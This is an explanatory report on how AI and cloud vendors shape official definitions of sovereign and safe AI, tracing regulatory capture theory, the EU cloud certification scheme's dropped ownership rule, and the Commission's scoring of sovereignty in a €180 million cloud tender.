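# How vendors shape the official definitions of sovereign, trustworthy and safe AI

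## How an official definition is written and what counts as capture

Governments use words such as "sovereign", "trustworthy" and "safe" when they buy, certify and regulate artificial intelligence, but none of the three has a settled technical meaning. A definition becomes official once it is in a law, a tender, a certification scheme or a recognised technical standard, and so has legal or purchasing consequences. Vendors, which here means companies of any size or nationality that sell AI, cloud or related services, help to write these definitions, usually in the open and often at a government's invitation, and their products then have to meet them.

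Small differences in wording can decide who wins a lot of business. Suppose a US company runs a data centre in Frankfurt through a German subsidiary, with staff who all live in the EU. One public buyer defines a sovereign cloud service as one that stores and processes its data inside the EU, and the service qualifies. Another buyer adds a ban on third-country control, which means that no person, company or state outside the EU may own the provider or decisively influence it. The same service now fails, and its European competitors have one rival fewer. Both wordings are defensible. The looser one keeps the data in the EU, and the stricter one also deals with the risk that a foreign government gives orders to the parent company. The US company will press for the first and some European companies for the second, and it is hard to say when that pressure has bent the definition away from its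 purpose.

### Where a word acquires force

The quickest route is procurement, or public purchasing. The buyer's officials write the tender, sometimes with consultants, and define the term through procurement criteria, which include pass-or-fail conditions and scored items that rank the remaining bids. Officials also score the bids, and the buyer signs the contract and pays. Vendors have no vote, but EU procurement law lets a buyer consult the market before it opens a tender, and a bidder can query a criterion or challenge it before a review body. The definition binds only that purchase, though other buyers may copy it.

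Certification is separate from the purchase. It is a form of conformity assessment, which covers any check that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements, including a vendor's declaration about its own product. In certification, a third party does the checking and confirms the result in writing. A public or private scheme owner writes the requirements, commonly with advice from experts whom vendors employ. The vendor then chooses and pays the certifier, which creates a conflict of interest. An official accreditation body, one per country in the EU, confirms that the certifier is competent and impartial enough for the work, but does not examine the product again. A certificate is worth money once customers ask for it, and it has legal weight when a statute or tender requires it.

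Standards bodies are slower and harder for an outsider to follow. They are usually private organisations in which experts and national delegations write technical standards. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards institutes. Each institute gathers experts from its country's companies, universities, public agencies and consumer groups, and sends some of them to an international drafting group that works by consensus. The institutes then vote on the draft, with one vote per country. It passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Companies have no vote at ISO, but an expert's employer generally pays for the months of meetings, which a large vendor can afford more easily than a charity or start-up. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications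 and related fields, admits companies directly as members. Standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. The EU links standards to its laws through harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding law.

AI rules rely on these channels because legislators write in general terms. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and leaves most of the detail to others. In the United States, Congress passes broad statutes and federal agencies turn them into specific rules. One reason is that AI changes quickly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many legal thresholds for advanced models predate "reasoning" models,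 which are built with large-scale reinforcement learning, and would have missed them even though they were plainly at the frontier. Another is that governments have limited staff to supervise many companies. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that private regulators, under government oversight, sell their services to AI companies, so that a government might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 firms. Ball proposes a related plan in which government-authorised private bodies certify developers that opt in, and certified developers gain protection from liability when customers misuse their models. In both schemes, the working definition of safe AI would come from organisations that compete for the business of the firms they judge. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and *Regulatory Markets* acknowledges that private regulators may collaborate with AI companies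 to cheat on the government's goals.

### What a charge of capture has to prove

In his classic article *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political influence could use the state's power to coerce to obtain cash, but a subsidy would attract newcomers who would then share it. Control over who may enter the market would keep the gain with the firms already there.

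Stigler's worked example is, in effect, a fight over a definition. In the early 1930s every US state regulated the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the railways' average hauls were longer and trucks therefore threatened them less, and where the roads were better. Heavy trucks damage poor roads, so the limits had a public reason as well as private ones, and anyone using his method cannot tell from the rule alone how much each contributed.

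Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness, and its main example is Stigler's line about industry acquiring regulation.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the stricter definition. Regulation is captured when, as written or as applied, it moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture should provide a falsifiable model of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly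 caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Much of the evidence offered for capture does not meet this standard. An industry's gain from a rule shows little, since nearly every rule redistributes money and so produces winners. The gain may come from bureaucratic drift, coincidence or a mistake, or it may be the by-product of a good rule. Evidence of motive is not enough either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law behind the new railway regulator, because the regulator could be made useful to the railways. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the regulator was captured, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it records only the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter. They admit that intent is hard to document, so their standard will miss some real capture. They accept this because they think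 false diagnoses are much more common.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a rule's public benefit, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, it would be better to scrap or replace the rule. A watered-down definition of "safe" may well be a case of weak capture, which would be a reason to repair it.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which Bruce Yandle wrote while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explains why the public purpose and the private one are so hard to separate. Baptists campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, and bootleggers welcome the same laws because they sell illegally on those days. Regulators are content because the rule is simple to administer. As a government economist, Yandle had noticed that industry representatives did not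 always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would succeed in removing them. In one of his examples, the London weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the realm to have London's dimensions.

### Dilution and exclusion

Vendors can push to loosen a definition so that more existing products meet it (dilution), or to tighten it so that competitors' products fail (exclusion). Carpenter and Moss make a similar distinction for regulation generally, between "corrosive" capture, which weakens rules or their enforcement, and the capture that concerned Stigler, which creates barriers to entry. In the Frankfurt example, a US vendor that lobbies to remove the ownership condition seeks dilution, and a European vendor that lobbies to add it seeks exclusion. Either vendor may be right about the public interest. A government may also want to shut out foreign suppliers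 for its own reasons, in which case the exclusion is trade or security policy and a local vendor's support for it does not prove capture.

Carpenter and Moss suggest that firms can unite more easily behind weaker rules, which save them all money, than behind entry barriers, which help some firms and hurt others. If that holds for AI, dilution should tend to come from trade associations that speak for a whole sector, and exclusion from particular companies or national groups. The competitors that exclusion would shut out would also have reason to expose it, whereas dilution may have no opponent with money at stake.

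*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early empirical study of capture in US AI policy. A former congressional staffer described to the researchers how a large company gets its existing practices written into regulation, which spares it new spending and forces competitors to match those practices.

### The evidence from AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024. Two were current or former congressional staff, five were researchers, and the rest came from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. None worked at the time for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each of them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and remedies officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy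 came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, the selective release or withholding of information in 9, intellectual or social status in 7, and the media in 7. The interviewees' examples of agenda-setting included the safety policies that companies write for themselves and then offer as a template for regulation.

Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules. Only three discussed attempts to use regulation against competitors, and one of those thought entry barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Some examples of weakening involved definitions. Industry had tried to widen the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Still, most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. The figures count mentions by a small sample, chosen partly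 for convenience, so they show what informed observers worried about most in early 2024, not what worked. Only one interviewee raised deliberate delay in standards bodies, which probably reflects who was interviewed as much as what happens in the committees.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) defined 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances in 100 articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and the evasion or contested reading of existing law. These instances are evidence of conduct, which is one part of the proof under the Carpenter and Moss standard, but counting them cannot show that a particular rule changed. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate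 hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. She argues that their accounts of what AI is made some forms of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American.

The most detailed figures come from *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026), which collected 13,698 public comments on 40 AI-related consultations by US federal agencies and analysed the 2,664 that were substantial and not near-copies of one another. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. This is evidence against the idea that companies use consultations to swamp officials with technical material. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite themselves either, as 38 organisations made over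 half of all self-citations and only ten of them were businesses. Trade associations, however, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, which may reflect a division of labour between companies and the bodies that represent them.

The study measures what commenters submitted to the consultations but not whether the comments affected the rules, partly because many of the consultations have not yet led to a rule. The earlier research that Tran and colleagues review is divided on this. Some of it finds that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Public comments are also only the most visible channel of influence, and a commenter who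 submits a thin comment may have had a long private meeting with officials.

### Expertise and dependence

The case for industry participation is strong. Wei and colleagues call some of it inevitable and desirable, because companies can give regulators technical knowledge and information about systems that outsiders cannot inspect. An official who defines "sovereign" without asking how cloud providers manage encryption keys, or "safe" without knowing what a developer can measure, may write a requirement that no company can meet or that every company already meets. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

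The same dependence is a recognised route to capture, and *Regulatory Markets* lists it beside lobbying and campaign finance. One of Wei's interviewees remembered a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials, who mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legislators should mostly refrain from writing technology-specific rules and rely on general law about fraud, harm and contract, because officials lack the knowledge to write such rules and will turn to the largest firms for it. This is a persuasive warning about statutes, but it helps much less with a tender, because a ministry that wants a sovereign cloud has to tell bidders what it means by "sovereign". The practical safeguard is to have somebody competent, who doesn't share the vendor's interest, check what the vendor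 says.

### Five questions for any definition

A reader can apply the Carpenter and Moss standard by asking five questions about any change in an official definition, whichever vendor would benefit.

1. What did the earlier text say? A shift needs a starting point, so this calls for a previous draft, law or tender and the purpose its drafters gave for it.
2. Who asked for what? Position papers, consultation replies, meeting registers and leaked drafts can settle this. A vendor's motive cannot.
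3. What changed? Only the wording counts here, since lobbyists exaggerate their victories and critics their defeats.
4. Whom did the change serve? The answer names the products that pass now and failed before, or the reverse, and what the public gained or lost.
5. What else could explain it? Candidates include trade commitments, cost, a shortage of qualifying suppliers, legal advice, a change of government and plain technical correction.

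In the Frankfurt data centre example, a draft tender might have excluded foreign-owned providers while the final version required only storage in the EU. A letter from the US company, sent between the two versions and asking for the exclusion to be removed, would show that the company tried to influence the tender. If the buyer justified the change with the letter's arguments, the attempt probably worked. If the buyer's lawyers had already advised that a trade agreement obliged it to admit foreign bidders, the letter may have made no difference. If the tender was meant to keep patient records beyond the reach of foreign courts, the final wording defeats that purpose regardless of who asked for it, but it is evidence of capture only if the letter influenced the change. A European vendor's letter asking for the ownership condition would need the same scrutiny.

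## The EU cloud security certificate and the sovereignty rule that was dropped

The ownership condition in the Frankfurt example resembles a real one. For about two years, drafts of an EU security certificate for cloud services barred providers under non-EU control from the highest grade. The EU's cybersecurity agency removed the rule in March 2024.

Cloud rules matter for AI because few organisations own enough computing power to run large models. Companies commonly rent this power over the network because building their own would be expensive and inflexible, according to the European Parliament's research service in *Cloud and AI development act* (EPRS, 2026). A ministry that buys a chatbot from a French or German developer may therefore still send its questions to machines that a US company operates. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, the three largest hyperscalers, held about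 65% of Europe's market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024, according to *Technical is political* (Bômont, 2025). European providers held 15%, down from more than 20% in 2017.

### Why ownership matters to data in Europe

The legal worry starts with the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018. A provider under US jurisdiction that receives a valid US warrant or similar order must hand over the data it controls, even if the servers are in Frankfurt. The provider can sometimes ask a court to cancel the order, but the customer may never learn that the order exists. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) covers intelligence gathering rather than crime. Since 2008 it has let the government compel US providers to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the programme as a whole but does not rule on each target.

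Both laws apply to a company wherever it stores data, so data held in the EU is still at risk if a US parent can reach it. European ownership reduces this risk but does not always remove it, because a European provider with enough business in the United States can also come under US jurisdiction. Supporters of an ownership rule also cite China's intelligence and cybersecurity laws. Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the keys, so the provider has nothing readable to hand over. That helps less with AI because a model normally has to work on readable text, although some newer processors keep data encrypted in memory while they compute.

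### The drafts

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 lets the European Commission ask ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to write certification schemes for the whole Union. In December 2019 the Commission requested a scheme for cloud services, now known as the EUCS, to replace separate national schemes and encourage Europeans to use the cloud.

*EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025) explains why the wording mattered. The certificate would be voluntary, but NIS2, a 2022 directive on network security, allows member states to require operators in fields such as energy, health care and public administration to use certified services. A provider shut out of the top grade could therefore lose many customers in government and critical sectors. Adoption would also end national schemes that cover the same services, including strict ones, unless a state needed its own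 for national security.

ENISA worked with a group of 20 industry members, including cloud providers, customers and certifiers, and about a dozen participants from accreditation bodies and member states. It published its first draft, *EUCS* (ENISA, 2020), in December 2020 and took public comments until February 2021. The draft had three assurance levels: basic, substantial and high. ENISA wrote that the scheme should not restrict where providers kept data or which country's law applied to them, but providers had to disclose both.

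Bômont reports that after the consultation, the Commission asked ENISA for a clause at the highest level that would keep data out of reach of non-European jurisdictions. Agence Europe's *Industry concerned about ENISA's proposed cybersecurity certification scheme for cloud services* (2022) records thirteen associations of providers and users objecting to specific sovereignty requirements in December 2022. The first such requirements are therefore older than May 2023, the date Eckhardt and Hoffmann give.

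The fullest version is ENISA's May 2023 draft, *EUCS* (2023), which divided the high level in two. The upper grade, CS-EL4, was for services whose breach could endanger public order, public safety, human life or health, or intellectual property. A provider at that grade needed its registered office and global headquarters in an EU country. It had to store and process customer data in the EU and run the service from there, with narrow exceptions. No undertaking based outside the EU could hold "effective control" of the provider, alone or jointly.

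ENISA borrowed its definition of control from EU merger law, where control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence through ownership, contracts or any other means. The draft also covered "negative" control, so a US shareholder with a small stake and a veto over major decisions could have disqualified the provider. A European company that ran US software under licence could still have passed, as long as the licence gave the US supplier no such influence. This is why Reuters described the rule as requiring US companies to form joint ventures with European ones.

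The lower of the two high grades, CS-EL3, had no ownership condition, but it required providers to promise in their contracts to consider only investigation requests made under EU or member-state law. A US company that made this promise and then received a CLOUD Act warrant would have had to break either the contract or US law.

ENISA's next draft, dated 22 March 2024, merged the two grades and deleted the annex that contained these rules. Providers only had to disclose where they stored and processed data and which laws applied to them, as Foo (2024) reported for Reuters. The only restriction left was that customer contracts had to be under the law and courts of an EU country. R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Score* calls the new disclosure document an "International Company Profile Attestation", in which a provider seeking the highest level lists the jurisdictions it is subject to. Member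 states could add sovereignty requirements to the attestation and write them into contracts without affecting the certificate.

A group of national certification authorities was due to approve the text on 18 June 2024. The item was removed from the agenda the weekend before because, according to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again*, the Commission had not yet said how far states could add their own criteria. The scheme was still a draft in October 2025. In March 2026 the American Chamber of Commerce in Germany updated its entry in the Bundestag's public lobby register, stating that it aimed to limit the scheme to security matters so that it would not fail completely.

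### France kept its rule

While the EU scheme stalled, France kept applying SecNumCloud, the scheme of its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. ENISA named SecNumCloud and Germany's C5 criteria among its most notable sources, and Bômont writes that the sovereignty clause is widely thought to come from SecNumCloud. Since version 3.2, published in March 2022, a SecNumCloud provider must have its registered office and main establishment in the EU. No single non-EU company may hold more than 24% of its capital or voting rights, and non-EU companies together may not hold more than 39%, nor may they have a veto.

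These caps exclude the US hyperscalers but leave room for their technology. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud services, and S3NS, controlled by Thales, offers Google's. ANSSI gave S3NS the qualification in December 2025. The French company's staff run the machines, and the US supplier has no access to customers' data. This protects the data well against the CLOUD Act, but the service still depends on software updates from the United States, which a US government could order the supplier to stop. The French certificate therefore shows who can reach the data, but it is much weaker evidence that a service would keep running through a serious dispute with Washington.

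Few other countries include sovereignty requirements in their national cloud schemes. Cullen International's *Only a few national cloud schemes include sovereignty and data residency requirements* (2026) surveyed 19 EU countries. The requirements it found included caps on non-EU shareholders' rights, a seat in the EU and legal independence from third countries.

### Who asked for what

The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which represents US companies, published a joint statement with other US industry associations in June 2022 and a detailed paper, *Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS)* (AmCham EU, 2023), a year later. The chamber called the headquarters and ownership rules discriminatory and wanted ENISA to adopt the scheme without them. As a fallback, it proposed limiting CS-EL4 to data bearing on defence, national security, state secrets and classified information.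 ENISA's list also included trade secrets and data covered by medical secrecy, which many companies and hospitals hold. The chamber also argued that CS-EL4 was in effect a fourth assurance level, although the Cybersecurity Act provides for only three.

Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google made similar demands in the Bundestag lobby register. Amazon Web Services' entry, *Europäisches Zertifizierungsschema für die Cybersicherheit von Cloud-Diensten (EUCS)* (2024), has the deletion of the sovereignty requirements in its title. Microsoft supported a harmonised scheme and opposed "immunity requirements", the industry's term for rules that shield a service from foreign law. Google opposed such requirements at national level, where the March 2024 draft had left the decision. All three companies filed their entries in late June 2024, three months after ENISA had dropped the rule. The entries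 are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but they do not show when the companies first made these demands or whether the demands had any influence.

Some large customers took the same side. AFME represents big US and European banks in Europe's wholesale financial markets, which feared a narrower choice of suppliers. Its *European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS)* (2024) "loudly" welcomed the removal. It also asked for the remaining contract-law rule to apply only to customers based in the EU.

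On the other side, European providers wrote an open letter in July 2022 urging ENISA not to give in to pressure. *Putting EU Digital Sovereignty and Single Market to the test*, a joint paper from European cloud providers and users, includes two later letters and calls for a "High+" level equivalent to the abandoned grade. The November 2023 letter has 19 signatories, among them OVHcloud, Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Ionos. The signatories describe the demand as "user-inspired", but nearly all of them sell cloud, telecoms or security services. Airbus and the electricity company EDF are the clear exceptions. In April 2024, 17 companies asked member states to reject the new draft, arguing that buyers would take the highest level as proof of protection it no longer gave.

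The paper's record of a September 2024 meeting offers better evidence of user demand, though the advocates compiled it. Crédit Agricole, a French bank that relies heavily on hyperscalers, wanted the extra level for legal and technical reasons. SiPearl, a European chip designer, said it had spent €18 million on its own data centres because no suitable certified service existed. The head of Gaia-X, a European association that sets rules for data sharing, guessed that perhaps 5% of user demand would need the association's own equivalent level. If he was right, the rule would have cost US providers little, provided that governments applied it only to the most sensitive data. AmCham's complaint about the broad list of data was therefore serious, whatever its motive.

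Orange and Capgemini signed the April 2024 letter, and an ownership rule modelled on the French one would have given them a protected market in which to sell Microsoft's products. It is therefore too simple to treat the signatories as companies that wanted US technology out of Europe.

### The governments

In July 2022 Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden signed a joint paper against the sovereignty requirement. They objected that it excluded too many companies and put political criteria into a technical scheme. By December 2023 the Netherlands was leading a group of twelve countries. France supported the requirement, and Bômont lists Italy, Spain and Germany as also supporting it.

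She traces the split partly to industrial ties. The Netherlands and Poland had agreements with US hyperscalers, and many French companies had already spent heavily to meet SecNumCloud. The Baltic and eastern states also face regular Russian cyberattacks and want the best ready-made protection they can buy, which often comes from American firms. Supporters of the rule worried more about US intelligence agencies reading their data.

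### Was either change capture?

The ownership rule was added to ENISA's text and later removed, so the five questions have to be answered separately for each change.

The addition of the sovereignty rule would be a case of exclusion if European providers had caused it, but evidence that they did is missing. The 2020 text had no such rule, the later one disqualified US companies, and European providers stood to gain, especially French ones that had already paid to comply at home. But the Commission requested the change, and it had warned in its data strategy of February 2020 that dependence on foreign cloud companies exposed Europeans' data to foreign law. The open letters defending the rule were written after it was already in the draft. Private lobbying may have come earlier, but the public record points to French policy and the Commission's own worries.

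The removal of the sovereignty rule is the more obvious candidate for capture, in the form of dilution, because US vendors asked for the deletion and got it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google became eligible for the highest level of certification. Banks kept their choice of supplier, but other buyers lost a common label for services beyond the reach of foreign orders. Whether the public interest lost depends on the aim used to judge the change. The March 2024 draft returned to the Commission's 2019 plan for harmonised security and wider use of the cloud, but it failed to keep the most sensitive data away from foreign authorities, since disclosure tells buyers about the risk without reducing it.

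Trade law is a rival explanation for why the rule was dropped. AmCham argued that the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement forbids governments from shutting foreign-owned firms out of public markets in advance, and that its services agreement probably forbids this too. ECIPE (2023), a free-trade think tank in Brussels, added that the EU would be doing what it had long told China to stop doing. The European providers replied that the services agreement has exceptions for privacy. Eckhardt and Hoffmann, who favour a sovereign European cloud policy, still found the sovereignty requirements in this scheme legally problematic. The concern was genuine, but France has had ownership caps since 2022, so trade law alone is unlikely to have forced ENISA to drop the rule.

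The governments' opposition explains more than the lobbying does. The Commission cannot adopt a scheme until a committee of member states has given its opinion, so a dozen opposed governments could make adoption very difficult whatever the lobbyists did. Vendors may have influenced those governments. The joint paper of July 2022 came only a month after the US associations' statement, and some of the signatories had deals with hyperscalers. But no public document shows that a government took its position from a vendor, and later events suggest that the positions were at least partly the governments' own. After Donald Trump's re-election, two of the rule's leading opponents were worried about depending on US companies, although those companies still wanted the same thing. Members of the Dutch parliament proposed that at least 30% of government systems run on Dutch or European clouds, and Denmark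 announced in June 2025 that it would start moving government systems off Microsoft software.

On this evidence, the removal does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The documents prove that US vendors sought the removal and benefited from it, but not that their efforts, rather than the twelve governments' objections, caused it.

The stalemate since then has suited some supporters of the dropped rule. The High+ paper called, "at the very least", for a freeze on the scheme until an alternative was found, and that is roughly what happened. France also has reason to prefer no EU certificate to one without the rule, because adoption could displace SecNumCloud. No EU certificate yet defines a sovereign cloud, and US hyperscalers sell regional services in Europe under that name. Bômont says these services offer real technical protection but cannot rule out outside interference.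 The Commission has since written its own definitions, first to score bids in a €180 million tender and then, in June 2026, in a proposed law.

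## How the European Commission scored sovereignty in a €180 million tender

In October 2025 the Commission invited bids to supply cloud services to the EU's own institutions, agencies and other bodies for six years. It wanted to rent computing power and storage, as well as platforms on which the institutions can build and run their own software. In *The Commission moves forward on cloud sovereignty* (2025), it promised contracts for up to four providers from an existing list of registered suppliers and described the tender as a benchmark for sovereignty in practice. The Commission awarded marks for degrees of sovereignty, whereas ENISA's abandoned rule was a yes-or-no test of ownership.

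### One questionnaire, two results

The definition is in the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), version 1.2.1, which divides sovereignty into eight objectives:

- **Strategic:** who controls and finances the provider, and whether the service could continue if a supplier withdrew its support.
- **Legal:** how far foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act reach the provider, and where its intellectual property is.
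- **Data and AI:** whether the customer alone controls the encryption keys, whether data stays in Europe, and how far the AI models are developed, trained and hosted under EU control.
- **Operational:** whether people in the EU can run the service without a foreign vendor, and how easily a customer can leave.
- **Supply chain:** where the hardware, its built-in code and the software come from.
- **Technology:** open standards, open licences and documentation.
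- **Security and compliance:** certificates, EU-based security teams, and the ability to write security patches without a non-EU vendor.
- **Environment:** energy, water, carbon and the reuse of hardware.

Bidders answered a questionnaire and supplied evidence, and officials used the answers twice. They first gave each bidder a grade on every objective, called a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL):

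- **SEAL-0, no sovereignty:** non-EU parties have exclusive control, entirely under non-EU law.
- **SEAL-1, jurisdictional sovereignty:** EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and non-EU parties still have exclusive control.
- **SEAL-2, data sovereignty:** EU law is enforceable, but non-EU parties have indirect control and important dependencies on them remain.
- **SEAL-3, digital resilience:** non-EU parties have only marginal control, and EU actors have meaningful but not full influence.
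- **SEAL-4, full digital sovereignty:** the EU has complete control, only EU law applies, and no critical dependency lies outside the EU.

The buyer sets a minimum level, which was SEAL-2 for this tender, and rejects any bid that falls below it on even one objective. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, released in June 2026 after the awards, explains that a bidder's overall level is its lowest level on any objective. According to the guidance, if a foreign supplier cuts off a SEAL-2 service, the service keeps running but gets no more updates or security patches, whereas SEAL-3 requires a complete guarantee that operations will continue. On the legal objective, SEAL-2 accepts a separate legal entity with limited exposure to foreign export controls, while SEAL-3 requires that non-EU law cannot apply at all.

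Officials then computed a sovereignty score to rank the bids that had passed. It rests on 48 criteria according to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026), although the guidance counts 43 questions, 19 of which bidders had to answer for every technical layer of the service. For each objective, officials divided the points a bidder earned by the maximum available and multiplied the result by a fixed weight. The score is the sum of the eight results:

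Sovereignty score = sum of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

Supply chain has the largest weight, at 20 out of 100, while legal exposure and security have 10 each. The Commission said it kept the legal weight low because other parts of the tender already contained significant safeguards on law and security. The sovereignty score counted towards the quality mark. According to the Publications Office of the EU's *Multiple Sourcing of EU Sovereign IaaS/PaaS Cloud Services*, quality made up 70% of the final assessment and price 30%.

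### How a foreign-linked bidder can come first

The figures below are invented. Bidder A is a European company with strong foreign links, bidder B is wholly EU-owned, and both reach SEAL-2 on every objective.

| Objective | Weight | A: share of points | A: result | B: share of points | B: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15 | 40% | 6.0 | 100% | 15.0 |
| Legal | 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 100% | 10.0 |
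| Data and AI | 10 | 90% | 9.0 | 80% | 8.0 |
| Operational | 15 | 90% | 13.5 | 70% | 10.5 |
| Supply chain | 20 | 60% | 12.0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| Technology | 15 | 70% | 10.5 | 60% | 9.0 |
| Security | 10 | 100% | 10.0 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Environment | 5 | 100% | 5.0 | 40% | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **71.0** | | **70.5** |

Bidder A ranks half a point above Bidder B on sovereignty, even though A earned only half of the legal points and B earned them all. A's environmental record alone gains it three points on B. If the Commission had moved five points of weight from supply chain to law, B would have led by 73.0 to 70.5. In practice, a half-point lead would rarely decide a contract. Even if sovereignty had made up the whole quality mark, the lead would have been worth 0.35 of a point in the final assessment, and a slightly lower price from B could have outweighed it.

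The minimum level excludes a bidder at SEAL-1 on law, however green its data centres are. Bastien Lachaud, a left-wing member of the French parliament, overlooked this in a written question of November 2025, which the Assemblée nationale published as *Risque pour la souveraineté française concernant le cloud européen*. He feared that a provider subject to US law could make up for poor legal marks with good marks elsewhere, and he wanted legal sovereignty to be a condition of entry. The tender already required this, but only at SEAL-2, which does not require immunity from foreign law. Above that level his objection holds, because good marks elsewhere compensate for weak legal ones.

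The minimum level also leaves a lot to judgement because the framework, unlike France's SecNumCloud, does not cap shareholdings. The US company with the Frankfurt data centre could argue that its German subsidiary is separate enough for the parent's control to count as "indirect", and the officials scoring the bid would have to decide whether to accept that.

### The four winners

The European Commission announced the results in April 2026 (*Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement*, 2026). The four contracts share a ceiling of €180 million, an average of about €30 million a year.

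| Winner | Partners | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Post Telecom (Luxembourg) | OVHcloud and Clever Cloud (France) | SEAL-3 |
| STACKIT (Germany), part of the Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl | none named | SEAL-3 |
| Scaleway (France), part of the Iliad Group | none named | SEAL-3 |
| Proximus (Belgium) | S3NS, Clarence and Mistral | SEAL-2 |

Mistral is a French AI developer. S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology, is a joint venture of Thales and Google Cloud, according to The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026). No US hyperscaler won a contract in its own name, but one of the four winning offers includes Google's technology.

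The European Commission defended this by arguing that non-European technology can meet the minimum level when EU companies operate it under strict conditions, and that having four suppliers protects the institutions against dependence on one. A good argument for this position is that S3NS already had the SecNumCloud qualification, so the strictest national scheme had accepted the same arrangement. The overall level is the lowest on any objective, so the group's SEAL-2 may reflect its reliance on Google's software rather than weak legal protection. The institutions can also use the levels to decide which systems to place with which supplier, and keep the most sensitive ones at SEAL-3.

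The announcement went too far in saying that the awarded providers "cannot be blocked by a non-EU third party". Under the Commission's later guidance, a SEAL-2 service may stop receiving security patches if its foreign supplier is cut off, and a cloud service without patches soon becomes unsafe. The announcement also gave each winner's level but not its sovereignty score, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the Proximus group outranked a losing bidder with fewer foreign ties.

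### "You can't be 75% organic"

The best-known objection came from CISPE, a trade association of cloud infrastructure providers in Europe, two weeks after the tender opened. CISPE's *No Such Thing as "75% Sovereign"* (2025) argued that a cloud service is either sovereign or not, just as food is either organic or not. CISPE said that a weighted average mixes impossible demands, such as EU control over every hardware component, with vague ones, such as "assurances against change of control", and leaves room to hide "inconvenient truths". A provider without European ownership could make up the lost points through investment or by taking part in EU schemes. CISPE predicted that most European providers would score lower than foreign hyperscalers.

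The criticism of averages is sound. In the invented example, a buyer who reads only "71" cannot see that bidder A did badly on law. But the Commission also used levels, which work much as CISPE wanted a label to work, since a service either reaches a level or does not. The comparison with food is less strict than it sounds, because organic labels allow a small share of non-organic ingredients.

The prediction about hyperscalers has been less accurate. Three of the four winners were European providers that develop their own technology, and they reached a higher level than the group using Google's software. The small Swedish provider Safespring gave itself 86.25% in *The EU just defined Sovereign Cloud, here is our score* (2025). This self-assigned score is weak evidence of sovereignty, but it shows that a European company expected to do well under the formula.

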